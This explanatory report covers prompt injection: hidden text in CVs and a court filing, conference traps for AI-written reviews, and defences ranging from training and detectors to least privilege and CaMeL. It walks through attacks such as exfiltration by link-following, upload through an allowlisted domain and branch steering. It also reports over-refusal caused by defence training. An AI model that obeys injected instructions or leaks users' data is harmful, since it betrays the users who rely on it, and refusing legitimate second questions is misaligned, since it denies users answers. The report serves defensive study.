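The highest estimate comes from a survey by the hiring platform Greenhouse, in which 41% of US job seekers admitted using hidden text to get past AI filters, according to Fortune (2025). Greenhouse estimates that 1% of the applications it handles contain hidden text. The gap is probably too large to be explained by people sending many applications and hiding text in only a few. Some respondents may have understood the question to include any use of AI to improve a CV. None of these figures shows whether hidden text helped anyone get an interview.

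### A court filing in Connecticut

On 24 July 2026 Matthew Elliott, who was suing a medical company without a lawyer, filed a motion in a Connecticut court that contained instructions in white three-point type. According to the court's description, quoted in Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings*, the text told any AI model that received the document to agree with the filing and work towards reversing a clerk's decision against Elliott. Ifrah Law says this is apparently the first confirmed injection aimed at an American court. Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections* (2026) reports that a Brazilian court had already fined two lawyers for similar white text.

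According to 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, someone at the court noticed unusual white space in the document. The court does not use AI to review filings, so the hidden text could not have affected the ruling. When 404 Media gave the motion to ChatGPT, the model ruled against Elliott and, when asked, said it had noticed the text and ignored it.

Elliott called the text an "audit" of whether the court used AI. Like the authors who claimed to be testing reviewers, Elliott had asked for a favourable result instead of a recognisable sign that an AI had read the document. A ruling in Elliott's favour would not have shown whether an AI had read the motion.

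Judge Walter Spader held that the attempt's failure did not excuse it. A court filing also goes to the other side, which must be able to see and answer whatever might influence the decision. Spader let the case continue but required Elliott to file on paper from then on.

### Are detection traps fair?

Defenders of detection traps argue that they harm only people who break a rule. ICML's trap comes closest to this. The reviewers under its ban on AI use had chosen the ban or said they would accept it, and nobody who strongly preferred to use AI had to follow it. The organisers also write that the trap was public knowledge for almost the whole review period, so it hardly deceived reviewers who followed the news.

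Even so, the trap affected people who had broken no rule. The organisers altered every PDF, including those sent to reviewers who were allowed to give papers to an AI. Kim and colleagues report that about 2.9% of these reviewers' reviews contained the planted phrases. The organisers took no action against them, but the conference had tampered with a tool it allowed them to use. Co-authors of the 497 rejected papers also lost their submissions because of someone else's review. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* warns of this penalty, but authors can't supervise a colleague's confidential review.

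Critics also worry about false accusations. ICML's calculation rules out coincidence but not misunderstanding. At NeurIPS, a reviewer wrongly suspected an author of cheating. Students can also be wrongly accused. The teacher who made the Trojan horse video accepted that a student might notice the hidden sentence and take it for part of the assignment. That student could fail the course for following it in good faith.

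The risk is greatest for people who use screen readers, which often work from the same underlying text as an AI. The University of Oregon's *AI Countermeasures and Accessibility* warns that traps meant for AI also catch disabled people. A blind student taking Howard's second quiz might hear six questions and answer all six. Such a student may never have used AI but would have to disclose a disability to clear their name. Teachers should therefore ask the student how a match came about before treating it as proof.

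Auer's main objection is that setting a trap treats reviewers as suspects and damages the trust that reviewing depends on. Nihar Shah, who led ICML's effort, told The Transmitter that researchers had shown "overwhelming support" for it because they were tired of reviews pasted from a chatbot. Both may be right about different reviewers. Auer's own mistake illustrates a more practical problem. Hidden text used to be strong evidence that an author was trying to cheat, but once conferences hide text too, a reviewer who finds it can't tell who put it there and may stop reporting it.

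Organisers could avoid much of this harm by announcing that their documents contain hidden checks and keeping only the phrases secret. Reviewers would then know whom to ask about text they found, and teachers could offer a clean copy to anyone who uses a screen reader. An announcement would warn some rule-breakers, but ICML still caught 506 reviewers with a hidden check that was already public.

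## Defences that train the model or filter its input

To stop a model from following hidden instructions like ICML's, a developer can train it to ignore instructions in outside text, or add a filter that screens the text before the model acts on it. Both methods stop most attacks that researchers already know. They are much weaker against an *adaptive attack*, in which the attacker knows the defence and adjusts to it. In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second* reported adaptive attacks on twelve published defences, and most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. Newer commercial models resist far more attacks in their developers' published tests, but attackers who can try repeatedly still succeed in some settings.

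### Marking outside text

The easiest defences to deploy change only the prompt. In *spotlighting*, the application puts markers around part of the context and tells the model how to treat the marked text. The version in *The Attacker Moves Second* marks the trusted text and tells the model to attend closely to it. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on agents, marks the untrusted text instead. It wraps each file or tool result in labels that name its source, then adds a warning not to follow instructions from untrusted data.

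*Prompt sandwiching* repeats the user's request after the outside text so that the model does not lose track of it. *INFUSE* includes a related but stricter method, in which the application puts the user's task in brackets, tells the model to follow only what is inside them, and adds a reminder after every tool result.

These methods need no training and work with any model, but they lengthen the prompt. They do well on fixed tests such as the standard attacks in AgentDojo, a 2024 agent benchmark, where attack success rates against spotlighting and sandwiching were as low as 1%. However, *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) reports only a modest improvement from a form of sandwiching that repeats the system prompt after the user's message, and says the method does not address indirect injection. The model can still ignore the markers and reminders,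 just as it can ignore role labels.

### Training on separate channels

StruQ, short for "structured queries", trains the model to follow instructions only from a designated part of the prompt. The application puts the instruction in one slot and the data in another, separates them with special tokens, and removes any copies of those tokens from the data. The training set consists of ordinary examples, some with an extra instruction inserted into the data slot. The model is trained to do the task in the instruction slot and ignore the inserted one.

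SecAlign, a successor, gives the model two answers to each doctored example and trains it to prefer the one that does the user's task over the one that follows the injected instruction. Meta SecAlign extends the approach to agents, and its paper reports an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks.

StruQ is the closest equivalent language models have to SQL's parameterised query, but the model has only learned from examples to separate instructions from data. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* notes that a model without this training may ignore the markers entirely. A company that rents a closed model therefore cannot add StruQ without the provider's help.

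The training can also make a model less useful. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, put two harmless questions in one prompt and counted how often the model refused to answer each. The table shows their results for MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Model | Training | Refused first question | Refused second question | Second question correct |
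|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | None added | 0.5% | 4.0% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3 | StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3 | SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% | 29.5% |
| Mistral | None added | 2.7% | 2.3% | 48.6% |
| Mistral | StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% | 19.1% |
| Mistral | SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% | 3.8% |

The trained models had apparently learned to treat anything late in a prompt as an attack. The training worked in the sense that they ignore text that looks like an injected task, but a user's second question looks much the same, so a user who asks two questions at once gets only one answer.

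Li and colleagues found two other shortcuts of this kind. Adding one word that is common in attacks, such as "override", raised refusals of harmless prompts by up to 50%, while an unrelated technical word did not. Accuracy also fell by up to 40% on subjects missing from the training data. With StruQ, Llama 3 wrote shorter answers and seemed to reason less before answering. These experiments covered two families of open models, so they don't show what drawbacks similar training has in the largest commercial systems.

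*AgentSys* (2026) notes that agents are useful because they are good at following instructions in their context, but as they have become better at this, they have also become more susceptible to injection.

### Ranking who may give instructions

StruQ has two slots, but a real application has more than two sources of input. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues proposed an *instruction hierarchy* that ranks these sources, with the developer's system prompt first, then the user, then outside material such as tool output. Trainers write examples in which a lower source contradicts a higher one and train the model to obey the higher one. OpenAI's role order for gpt-oss is a hierarchy of this kind. According to *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, this training makes models more resistant to conflicting instructions from less trusted sources but requires access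 to the model's internals.

Developers without that access can write the ranking into the system prompt. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tested a generic version, which gives the same three-level order everywhere, and a detailed version, which also names the organisation, the agent's role and the sources that count as authoritative for the task. For example, the detailed prompt for an accounts agent might rank the supplier register above any bank details in an email. The researchers wrote the detailed version for their own benchmark and warn that its results may overstate how well such prompts work elsewhere.

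Ranking instructions mainly helps when two of them conflict. The hidden sixth question in Howard's algebra quiz did not contradict the request to complete the answer sheet, so both assistants answered it. A model may also misjudge where a passage came from, since Ye and colleagues found that how text sounds can outweigh its label.

Pasted text is harder still, because the application labels everything in the chat box as the user's message. When someone pastes in an email, the ranking gives its text the same authority as the user's own instructions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 is an example. Its *System Card* (2026) reports injection results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every test, but also a greater tendency to follow some malicious instructions. *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026), from the technology site Digital Matters, reports that resistance improved for web pages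 and tools but got worse for text that users paste in. Anthropic's guide for programmers, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, lists the handling of pasted text among the behaviours that differ from the previous model.

### Detectors

A detector is a separate program that checks whether a text contains an injection. If it flags one, the application can remove the passage, warn the user or stop.

In *Detecting Prompt Injection Attacks Against Application Using Classifiers*, Shaheer, Hamid and colleagues (2025) describe a simple detector. They took attack texts from a 2023 competition and substituted random strings for the phrase that most attackers had tried to elicit, so that the detector could not rely on it. For harmless examples, they used sentences from a reading test based on Wikipedia articles. They removed duplicates, kept equal numbers of attacks and harmless examples, and set aside a fifth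 of the data for testing. They converted each text into up to 1,000 numbers that reflect how distinctive its words are, then trained several kinds of classifier, including one that combines 100 decision trees, to separate attacks from harmless text.

The choice of harmless examples strongly affects what a classifier learns to detect. If they come from an encyclopedia, the classifier can score well by telling orders from facts, because attacks give orders and encyclopedia sentences state facts. It might then flag a recipe or an instruction manual.

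PromptGuard, PIGuard and Protect AI's detector use the same approach, with a small language model as the classifier. *INFUSE* also tests Llama Guard and Qwen Guard, which classify each text according to a written prompt. In another of its defences, a model rewrites outside text to remove anything that resembles a command. This would protect a summary of a news story, but could remove necessary steps from a set of assembly instructions.

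Some detectors check how a model responds to a text rather than how the text is worded. Data Sentinel gives a separate model a secret key to repeat, together with the suspect text. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text probably contains an injected instruction. MELON runs the agent twice, and in the second run it replaces the user's task with a request to summarise the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool calls in both runs, an instruction in the results probably caused them. The second run adds computation to every task.

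How well a detector works also depends on where the developer puts it. *CrackedPDFs* recommends inspecting a PDF before extraction, because the extractor discards the colours, fonts and positions that show a sentence was never visible. A filter on web pages cannot catch an instruction that is already in the assistant's memory. Chu sorted published work by which part of an agent is attacked and how long the attack takes to have its effect, giving 28 combinations. Seven had no published defence, and researchers had documented attacks in three of those seven.

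### Why rare attacks cause false alarms

Even an accurate detector will mostly be wrong when nearly everything it reads is harmless. Khodayari and colleagues found instructions for AI systems on 9,676 pages among 1.2 billion addresses. Suppose a detector catches 95% of such pages and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others:

- Correct flags: 0.95 × 9,676 ≈ 9,200
- False alarms: 0.001 × 1,200,000,000 ≈ 1,200,000
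- Share of flags that are correct: 9,200 ÷ 1,209,200 ≈ 0.8%

An agent that read 1,000 random pages a day would get about one false alarm a day and encounter a real injected instruction about once every four months. Its user would soon ignore the warnings. For half of the flags to be correct, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about one harmless page in 130,000.

Test results look better because injections are far more common in the test data than on the open web. If half of the texts were attacks, as in the data of Shaheer and colleagues, 99.9% of this imaginary detector's flags would be correct. If one text in 100 were an attack, 91% would be. A detector may therefore be worth having in an inbox that criminals target, even if it is a nuisance on the open web.

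The strongest detector in *CrackedPDFs* scored 0.960 on F1, a measure that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct. A third of the test files contained injections. If injections were as rare as they are on the web, the detector's 4% false-alarm rate would mean that only about one flag in 5,000 was correct.

Developers can make a detector less sensitive to reduce false alarms, but it will then miss more attacks. Anthropic describes the same trade-off for the classifiers that block dangerous requests to its models. It chose a wider safety margin for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models, so the classifiers catch more harmful requests but also block more harmless ones. A false alarm may do no harm if the application only removes a sentence from a summary, but it could do a lot if the application stops an agent halfway through a booking.

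### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

*The Attacker Moves Second*, a paper whose writers included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, objects that most designers test their defences with a list of known attacks or an automated attack designed for another system. Research on image classifiers had the same problem a decade earlier, when variants of simple attacks regularly broke defences published at leading conferences.

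The researchers chose twelve defences, ten mainly against prompt injection and two against jailbreaking. For each, they picked the attack method they thought most likely to work. In the automated methods, a program repeatedly proposes a text, observes how the defended system responds and scores the result. The researchers checked the successes by hand, since a program can find ways to raise its score without achieving the attacker's goal. They also held an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants could watch the agent work, but did not know whether a defence was in place.

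The table gives the results of the automated attacks on the ten injection defences.

| Defence | Type | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompt | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Prompt | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Training | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Training | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Detector | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Detector with a secret key | Every case tested |
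| MELON | Detector with a second run | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the method |

Fixed attacks had succeeded about 1% of the time against spotlighting and sandwiching and 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign, and Data Sentinel, according to its designers, had missed almost nothing. Adaptive attacks also defeated both jailbreaking defences, with success rates of 98% and 100%. The contestants beat every challenge. In a selected set of scenarios used to compare automated search with human attackers, the search succeeded in 69% and the people collectively succeeded in all of them.

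These percentages do not show which defence is best, because the researchers tested different defences on different benchmarks. They also do not show how often an injection in a stranger's email would succeed, because the attackers had a large computing budget, and those attacking detectors received the detector's confidence score after each attempt. The researchers argue, however, that a defence should hold against someone who knows how it works, and that it is not secure if a cluster of ordinary processors can break it in a day.

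That standard suits a company deciding whether to let an agent handle payments, since an attacker may have good reason to spend the money on an attack. It is less useful for judging how much a filter would reduce everyday nuisance attacks. The researchers still recommend detectors as an easy way to block unsophisticated attacks, and most hidden instructions found on websites are unsophisticated.

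Anthropic has since adopted the argument in its own testing. In its September 2026 safety test report (system card) for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic cites the paper and warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security. This endorsement is not entirely independent, because two of the paper's main contributors worked at Anthropic and OpenAI.

### What repeated attempts do to a success rate

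Even a low success rate adds up if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. To keep that chance below 10%, a developer would need to cut the success rate per attempt to about 0.1%.

In practice, the chance of at least one success rises more slowly than it would if attempts were independent, as happened with Opus 4.5 in Gray Swan's competition. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, tested as an agent operating a computer through its screen. Without additional safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. At that rate, eight independent attempts would have a more than 78% chance of at least one success, but the measured figure reached 78.6% only by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, it was 57.1% after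 200 attempts.

Even so, a rate for one attempt can hide a serious weakness, so a developer's figure means little unless it comes with the number of attempts.

### What the developers' figures show

The first of two tests in the Fable 5.1 system card is a benchmark that Gray Swan built from attacks submitted to its competitions. Gray Swan selected 1,804 attacks that had worked on many models and ran them in 37 scenarios. Within 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1, 4.8% against Opus 5 and 6.5% against Fable 5. On the first attempt, the rates were 0.1%, 0.4% and 0.6%. Most of the successes against Fable 5.1 were in scenarios where it operated a computer through the screen. Among other companies' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, at 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most of the rest were between 24% and 53%.

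The second test used Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, against coding agents, with 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Anthropic ran the test with and without its *probes*, detectors that inspect tool results before the model acts on them. The table gives the results with the models' reasoning mode on.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded, no probes | Scenarios breached, no probes | Attempts that succeeded, with probes | Scenarios breached, with probes |
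|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 2.42% | 20 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

The probes stopped more than three quarters of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded on Fable 5.1, but a persistent attacker still succeeded in 18 scenarios, down from 31. For Sonnet 5 with reasoning switched off, attacks succeeded slightly more often with the probes (0.20%) than without them (0.15%). The difference, about four successes in 8,000 attempts, is probably due to chance.

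Shade practised on the same scenarios, an advantage few real attackers have. However, it practised against earlier Claude models and then ran unchanged against the new ones, so it was less adaptive than the attackers in *The Attacker Moves Second*, who adjusted to the defence they faced. This may largely explain why detectors look useful in one set of results and almost useless in the other.

In its coverage of Opus 5, The Decoder reported that attacks on browser agents failed in all 129 test scenarios. If the true breach rate in similar scenarios were 2%, a set of 129 would still produce no breaches about 7% of the time. The result is compatible with OpenAI's admission the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved, although The Decoder contrasted the two.

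Anthropic released newer models than these, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, in November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the system card released with them.

### Why the figures don't make a ranking

Anthropic's two tests rank its models differently. Of the three Claude models, Fable 5.1 was the one against which attacks succeeded least often on Gray Swan's benchmark, but attacks on coding agents succeeded against it more than three times as often as against Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes Fable 5 as the company's most capable generally available model. The coding results therefore fit the observation in *AgentSys* that capability and susceptibility can rise together, but the improvement from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 on Gray Swan's benchmark does not.

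A model's score can also change without any change to the model. In July, The Decoder gave Opus 5's attack success rate on the Gray Swan benchmark as 2.0% within 15 attempts. In September it was 4.8%, after Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results. Opus 4.6 had a rate of 0% over 200 attempts in the coding test reported in February, but this does not show that it is safer than Opus 5, because the scenarios and the attacker may also have been different.

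Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. Gray Swan tested Claude models without injection-specific safeguards but, as far as Anthropic knows, tested other companies' models with whatever safeguards their public versions include. Anthropic leaves out models that contestants had attacked in the competitions, which tend to do worse because the attacks are tailored to them.

The benchmark results for Fable 5.1 include answers from an older model, Opus 4.8, which takes over when Fable 5.1's safety classifiers block a request. This happened in 23% of the benchmark runs and about half of the runs involving code. It made little difference to the result, with one successful attack in 1,653 runs by Opus 4.8 and four in 5,471 runs by Fable 5.1.

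The most informative comparisons keep the model and the attacker the same and change only the safeguards. Anthropic did this for its browser extension, using an attacker that combined many known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment. It reports that 13.8% of attacks on Sonnet 4.5 succeeded without safeguards, 10.8% with the original safeguards and 1.9% with improved ones. For Opus 4.5, the rates were 8.0%, 7.6% and 1.4%. Adding the improved safeguards to Sonnet 4.5 therefore reduced successful attacks more than switching to Opus 4.5 without safeguards.

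## Defences that limit what the application can do

Because training and filters still let some injections through, other defences use ordinary software to limit what the application can do. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) state in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger a consequential action. Designs that come close to this strict standard can stop an injection from sending a file or moving money, even if a model follows it, but the injection can still distort an answer. These designs also usually make the agent less useful.

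### Restricting access

The simplest measure is *least privilege*, which means giving a program only the access its task requires. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes a coding agent that a developer has asked to fix a bug. The agent can read the code, run approved tests and open a draft change, but it cannot put code into production. If a file in the project contains instructions to install unapproved software and switch off a security test, the project's rules should block both. The agent may still waste time or draft a harmful change, but it cannot deploy that change.

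OpenAI suggests judging an agent by the most serious action it can complete before an independent decision is required. That depends on how its permissions combine. Permission to read customer records and permission to send email may each be routine, but together they allow an injection to leak the records. An update may also give a read-only connector the ability to change data, so OpenAI advises companies to block new functions until someone has reviewed them.

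### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

A vendor can protect its own product from leaks by removing any one part of what Willison (2025) calls the "lethal trifecta": private data, text from an attacker, and a way to send data out. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, he warns that no vendor can do this for users who combine tools from different makers. For example, one tool may read the user's files while another fetches web pages, and the danger exists only once the user connects both.

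Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the trifecta into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three properties should not run without supervision, such as human approval of its actions. The third property includes changing things, so the rule also covers an injection that deletes files without stealing any.

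An email assistant normally has all three properties. Meta describes three ways to remove one of them: the assistant could process only emails from trusted senders, run in a test environment without real data, or send email only to trusted recipients unless the user approves the draft. The first option rules out enquiries from new customers and the second rules out real mail, so restricting what the assistant can send will often be the most practical choice.

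The properties are less clear-cut than the rule makes them seem. For example, a trusted friend may forward a hostile email. An agent without private data can still post spam. Meta says the rule does not solve this problem, and lists false information in an agent's answer as another harm that can remain.

### Limiting where a browser agent can go

A browser agent that uses its owner's accounts usually has all three properties. One remedy is to remove its access to those accounts. In another of Meta's examples, a research assistant can open any page and fill in forms, but its browser has no saved logins. The attack on Comet would have failed in such a browser because it depended on access to the user's Gmail account.

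Designers can also restrict which web addresses the agent opens, since an address can contain stolen data. The travel assistant in Meta's example opens only addresses that come from trusted sources, never ones it has composed itself.

Rules about which web addresses a model may open are hard to make complete. Willison (2026), in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, explains how Ayush Paul got past one in Claude. Claude's web-fetching tool could open addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, and links on pages it had already fetched. Paul built a site with a link for each letter and got Claude to spell out the user's name, home city and employer by following one link after another. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages.

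Lists of approved sites have failed because they approved a domain without controlling who would receive the data there. By default, Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, could send data only to certain domains, including one that belonged to Anthropic. PromptArmor got the agent to upload a user's files to an attacker's account on that domain. The default list in Google's coding tool Antigravity included a public service for recording web requests, where anyone could collect the data.

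OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, released in June 2026, limits the outgoing requests that ChatGPT can make. Willison welcomes it because the limits don't depend on a model's judgement, but infers that ChatGPT's default settings lack robust protection against determined attackers. The mode also removes useful functions, so OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, recommends it for people at higher risk.

### Separating reading from acting

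Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs that keep outside text away from decisions about what to do. The table shows what an injection could still achieve against each.

| Pattern | How it works | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never receives the results | Nothing, if it is in the results |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside text | Change the content of a planned email |
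| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document wrongly classified |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another without tools reads outside text | Change the values the second model extracts |
| Code then execute | The planning model writes a program that calls the tools and the reading model | Change the values the program handles |
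| Context minimisation | The application removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence steps before the removal |

Suppose an agent must find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. If one model reads every file and sends the email, a malicious file could make it send other documents to an attacker. In the map-reduce pattern, a separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file could still be included in the email, but an attacker could achieve the same by sending a real invoice.

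These patterns work by giving up some flexibility. A customer service bot that only needs to find an order or point to the password page can use an action selector, but a general assistant can't, because nobody can list everything its users will ask for. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models.

### How CaMeL handles a request

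CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is the best-known example of the code-then-execute pattern. It builds on the dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. Willison (2025) explains how CaMeL fixes a flaw in the dual LLM pattern in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send Bob the budget. The *privileged model* receives this request and descriptions of the available tools, but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, roughly like this:

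```
email = get_last_email()
address = ask_reader("Find Bob's address", email, format=EmailAddress)
budget = get_file("budget.xlsx")
send_email(to=address, attachment=budget)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, then runs the program:

1. It fetches the email and records where it came from. The privileged model never sees the text.
2. It gives the email to a *quarantined model*, which has no tools and must return an email address. If the email contains an injection, this model may return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. It cannot send anything or add a line to the program.
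3. It stores the answer as `address`. Because the answer came from the email, it inherits the record of an untrusted source.
4. It fetches the budget and records who is allowed to read it.
5. Before sending, it checks these records against a policy. The policy might allow the file to go only to people who are permitted to read it. The attacker is not one of them, so the interpreter blocks the email or asks the user.

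With the dual LLM pattern alone, the attacker would have received the budget without having to change the plan, which was to send the file to whatever address the quarantined model found. In CaMeL, the records attached to each value are called *capabilities*. The general technique of tracking and restricting where data goes is called *information-flow control*.

The interpreter does not check whether an address is Bob's. If the policy lets the whole finance team read the budget, an injection could still redirect it to someone else on that team. If Bob is a new contact, the interpreter may block sending the budget to his correct address. Someone therefore has to write good policies and keep them up to date, which the CaMeL paper acknowledges is a burden.

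### Results and cost

CaMeL's designers reported that it "effectively solves" the AgentDojo benchmark. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested it on newer models in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. They divided AgentDojo's tools among small teams of agents and ran 949 attacked tasks for each model and setting. They used no policies on where data could go, so the results measure only the effect of separating planning from reading.

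| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The average fell from 12.9% to 0.2%, and two older models accounted for almost all of the drop. The attacks never worked on GPT-5.5, so this test cannot show whether CaMeL would help it. The case for using CaMeL with newer models rests on its design, which prevents an injection from adding a step to the program even if it fools the quarantined model.

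On 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark about managing industrial equipment, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average drop was 13.4 points.

Most failures occurred because the privileged model has to write the whole plan before the data has been read. CaMeL can only follow steps already in the program, whereas an ordinary agent can change its plan when it finds something unexpected. CaMeL therefore has difficulty with a request such as "do what my manager's email asks". In some failed tasks, one agent could not find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates, and the program continued unchanged.

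Ma and Schmid (2026), in *SecureClaw*, report a larger loss of usefulness. An agent without defences completed 68 of 97 ordinary tasks in AgentDojo. Their adapted version of CaMeL completed only 29 but blocked all 629 attacks, while their own system completed 59 and let through four attacks. They were comparing a competitor's design with their own, and their main tests used GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that stronger models generally lose less usefulness.

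### Successors to CaMeL

SecureClaw lets the agent change its plan as it works. The agent receives a short summary of each protected document and a reference number in place of the document itself. When the agent tries to send something, a separate program approves the exact request, including the recipient. Another program then checks that nothing has changed, retrieves the document and sends it. The summaries can include up to 512 characters from each text field, so some outside text still reaches the planning model.

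Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL's protection can fail when several agents work together, even if each one uses it. In their demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. One agent fetched the records, which contained an injection. A coordinating agent put the summary into a message to a third agent, which treated the whole message as its user's request and also emailed the records to an outsider. Their extension, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately. No attacks succeeded against it in the benchmark, but task success on AssetOpsBench fell by another 3.2 points on average.

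*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the possible paths through the program before any of it runs. Suppose a company's policy requires an agent to get approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL might detect that approval was missing only at the last step, after a long investigation. CaMeLoT finds the path that lacks approval before the program starts and sends it to the privileged model, which can add the missing approval step. The method simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe program.

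Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect in this way, because they normally look at the screen before every step. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model plan in advance for many possible screens. The average plan contained 41 tool calls, compared with about five in AgentDojo, and roughly half of each plan never ran. The agent kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks.

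### What the guarantees cover

If CaMeL's interpreter works correctly, outside text cannot add an action to the program. If the policies are also right, outside text cannot make the program send data to someone who should not have it. Both guarantees hold even if an injection succeeds against the quarantined model.

Outside text can still influence which part of the program runs. Foerster and colleagues call this *branch steering*. Many of their plans included a step for closing cookie notices, so they disguised an advert as a cookie notice. The model that read the screen reported the advert's button, and the agent clicked through to the attacker's site. Every action was in the approved plan. A policy that forbids emails to strangers is much easier to write than one for clicks, because a click's effect depends on what is under the pointer.

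The software that enforces a guarantee can also have gaps. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), Garby, Gordon and Sands prove that, in their system, changing untrusted data cannot affect any value marked as trusted. CaMeL's interpreter does not guarantee this. Suppose a program sets `urgent` to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if an email mentions a deadline. If it doesn't, the value stays "no" and may keep its trusted label, even though the email determined the result. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that multi-CaMeL inherits this fault.

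Even a perfect interpreter could not guarantee that an answer is true. If a user asks for a summary of the council's bin page, the program fetches the page, has the quarantined model summarise it and displays the result. An injection can make that model write that the £52 subscription is free. A poisoned review could also push one hotel to the top of a list of recommendations. If the user then books that hotel, the attacker has achieved their goal through an action the user authorised.

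### Asking the user

Meta's rule and CaMeL both fall back on asking the user to approve doubtful actions. This works only if the user reads the request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes *approval fatigue*, in which people who receive many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Users of Claude Code approved 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most commands a coding agent proposes are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran a controlled study with 1,053 paid developers. As Willison explains, Anthropic replaced one request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command, which only 13.6% of the developers refused.

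Hyrax's *Claude Code Goes Auto-Default Aug 14* (2026) reports that about 17% of paid testers refused the command early in a session, and about 5% refused it after 50 or more approval requests. Fatigue evidently made them less careful, but most approved the command even early in a session. Paid testers may take less care than people working on their own projects.

By contrast, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed. This high rate suggests that they were reading the plans, although they may have rejected them only because they wanted the work done differently. This supports asking users fewer, larger questions. If an agent asks for approval 100 times a day and one request in 10,000 is harmful, a harmful request will appear on average once every 100 days, and few users would still be reading closely by then.

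OpenAI recommends requiring approval for consequential actions, such as moving money, changing live systems or sending out sensitive data, and letting routine work proceed without it. It also advises companies to show reviewers the proposed effect and destination of each action. A request to send the budget to an unknown address outside the company is easier to judge than a request to use email.

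It is hard to decide which actions are consequential, because one that sounds harmless can still leak data. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send email to the user's own inbox without approval. Willison describes how an injection could put an outside image in such an email. When the user opened it, the image request could leak links for downloading the user's files. Approval can also come too late, since refusing to send a message does not undo the agent's access to the private data in it.

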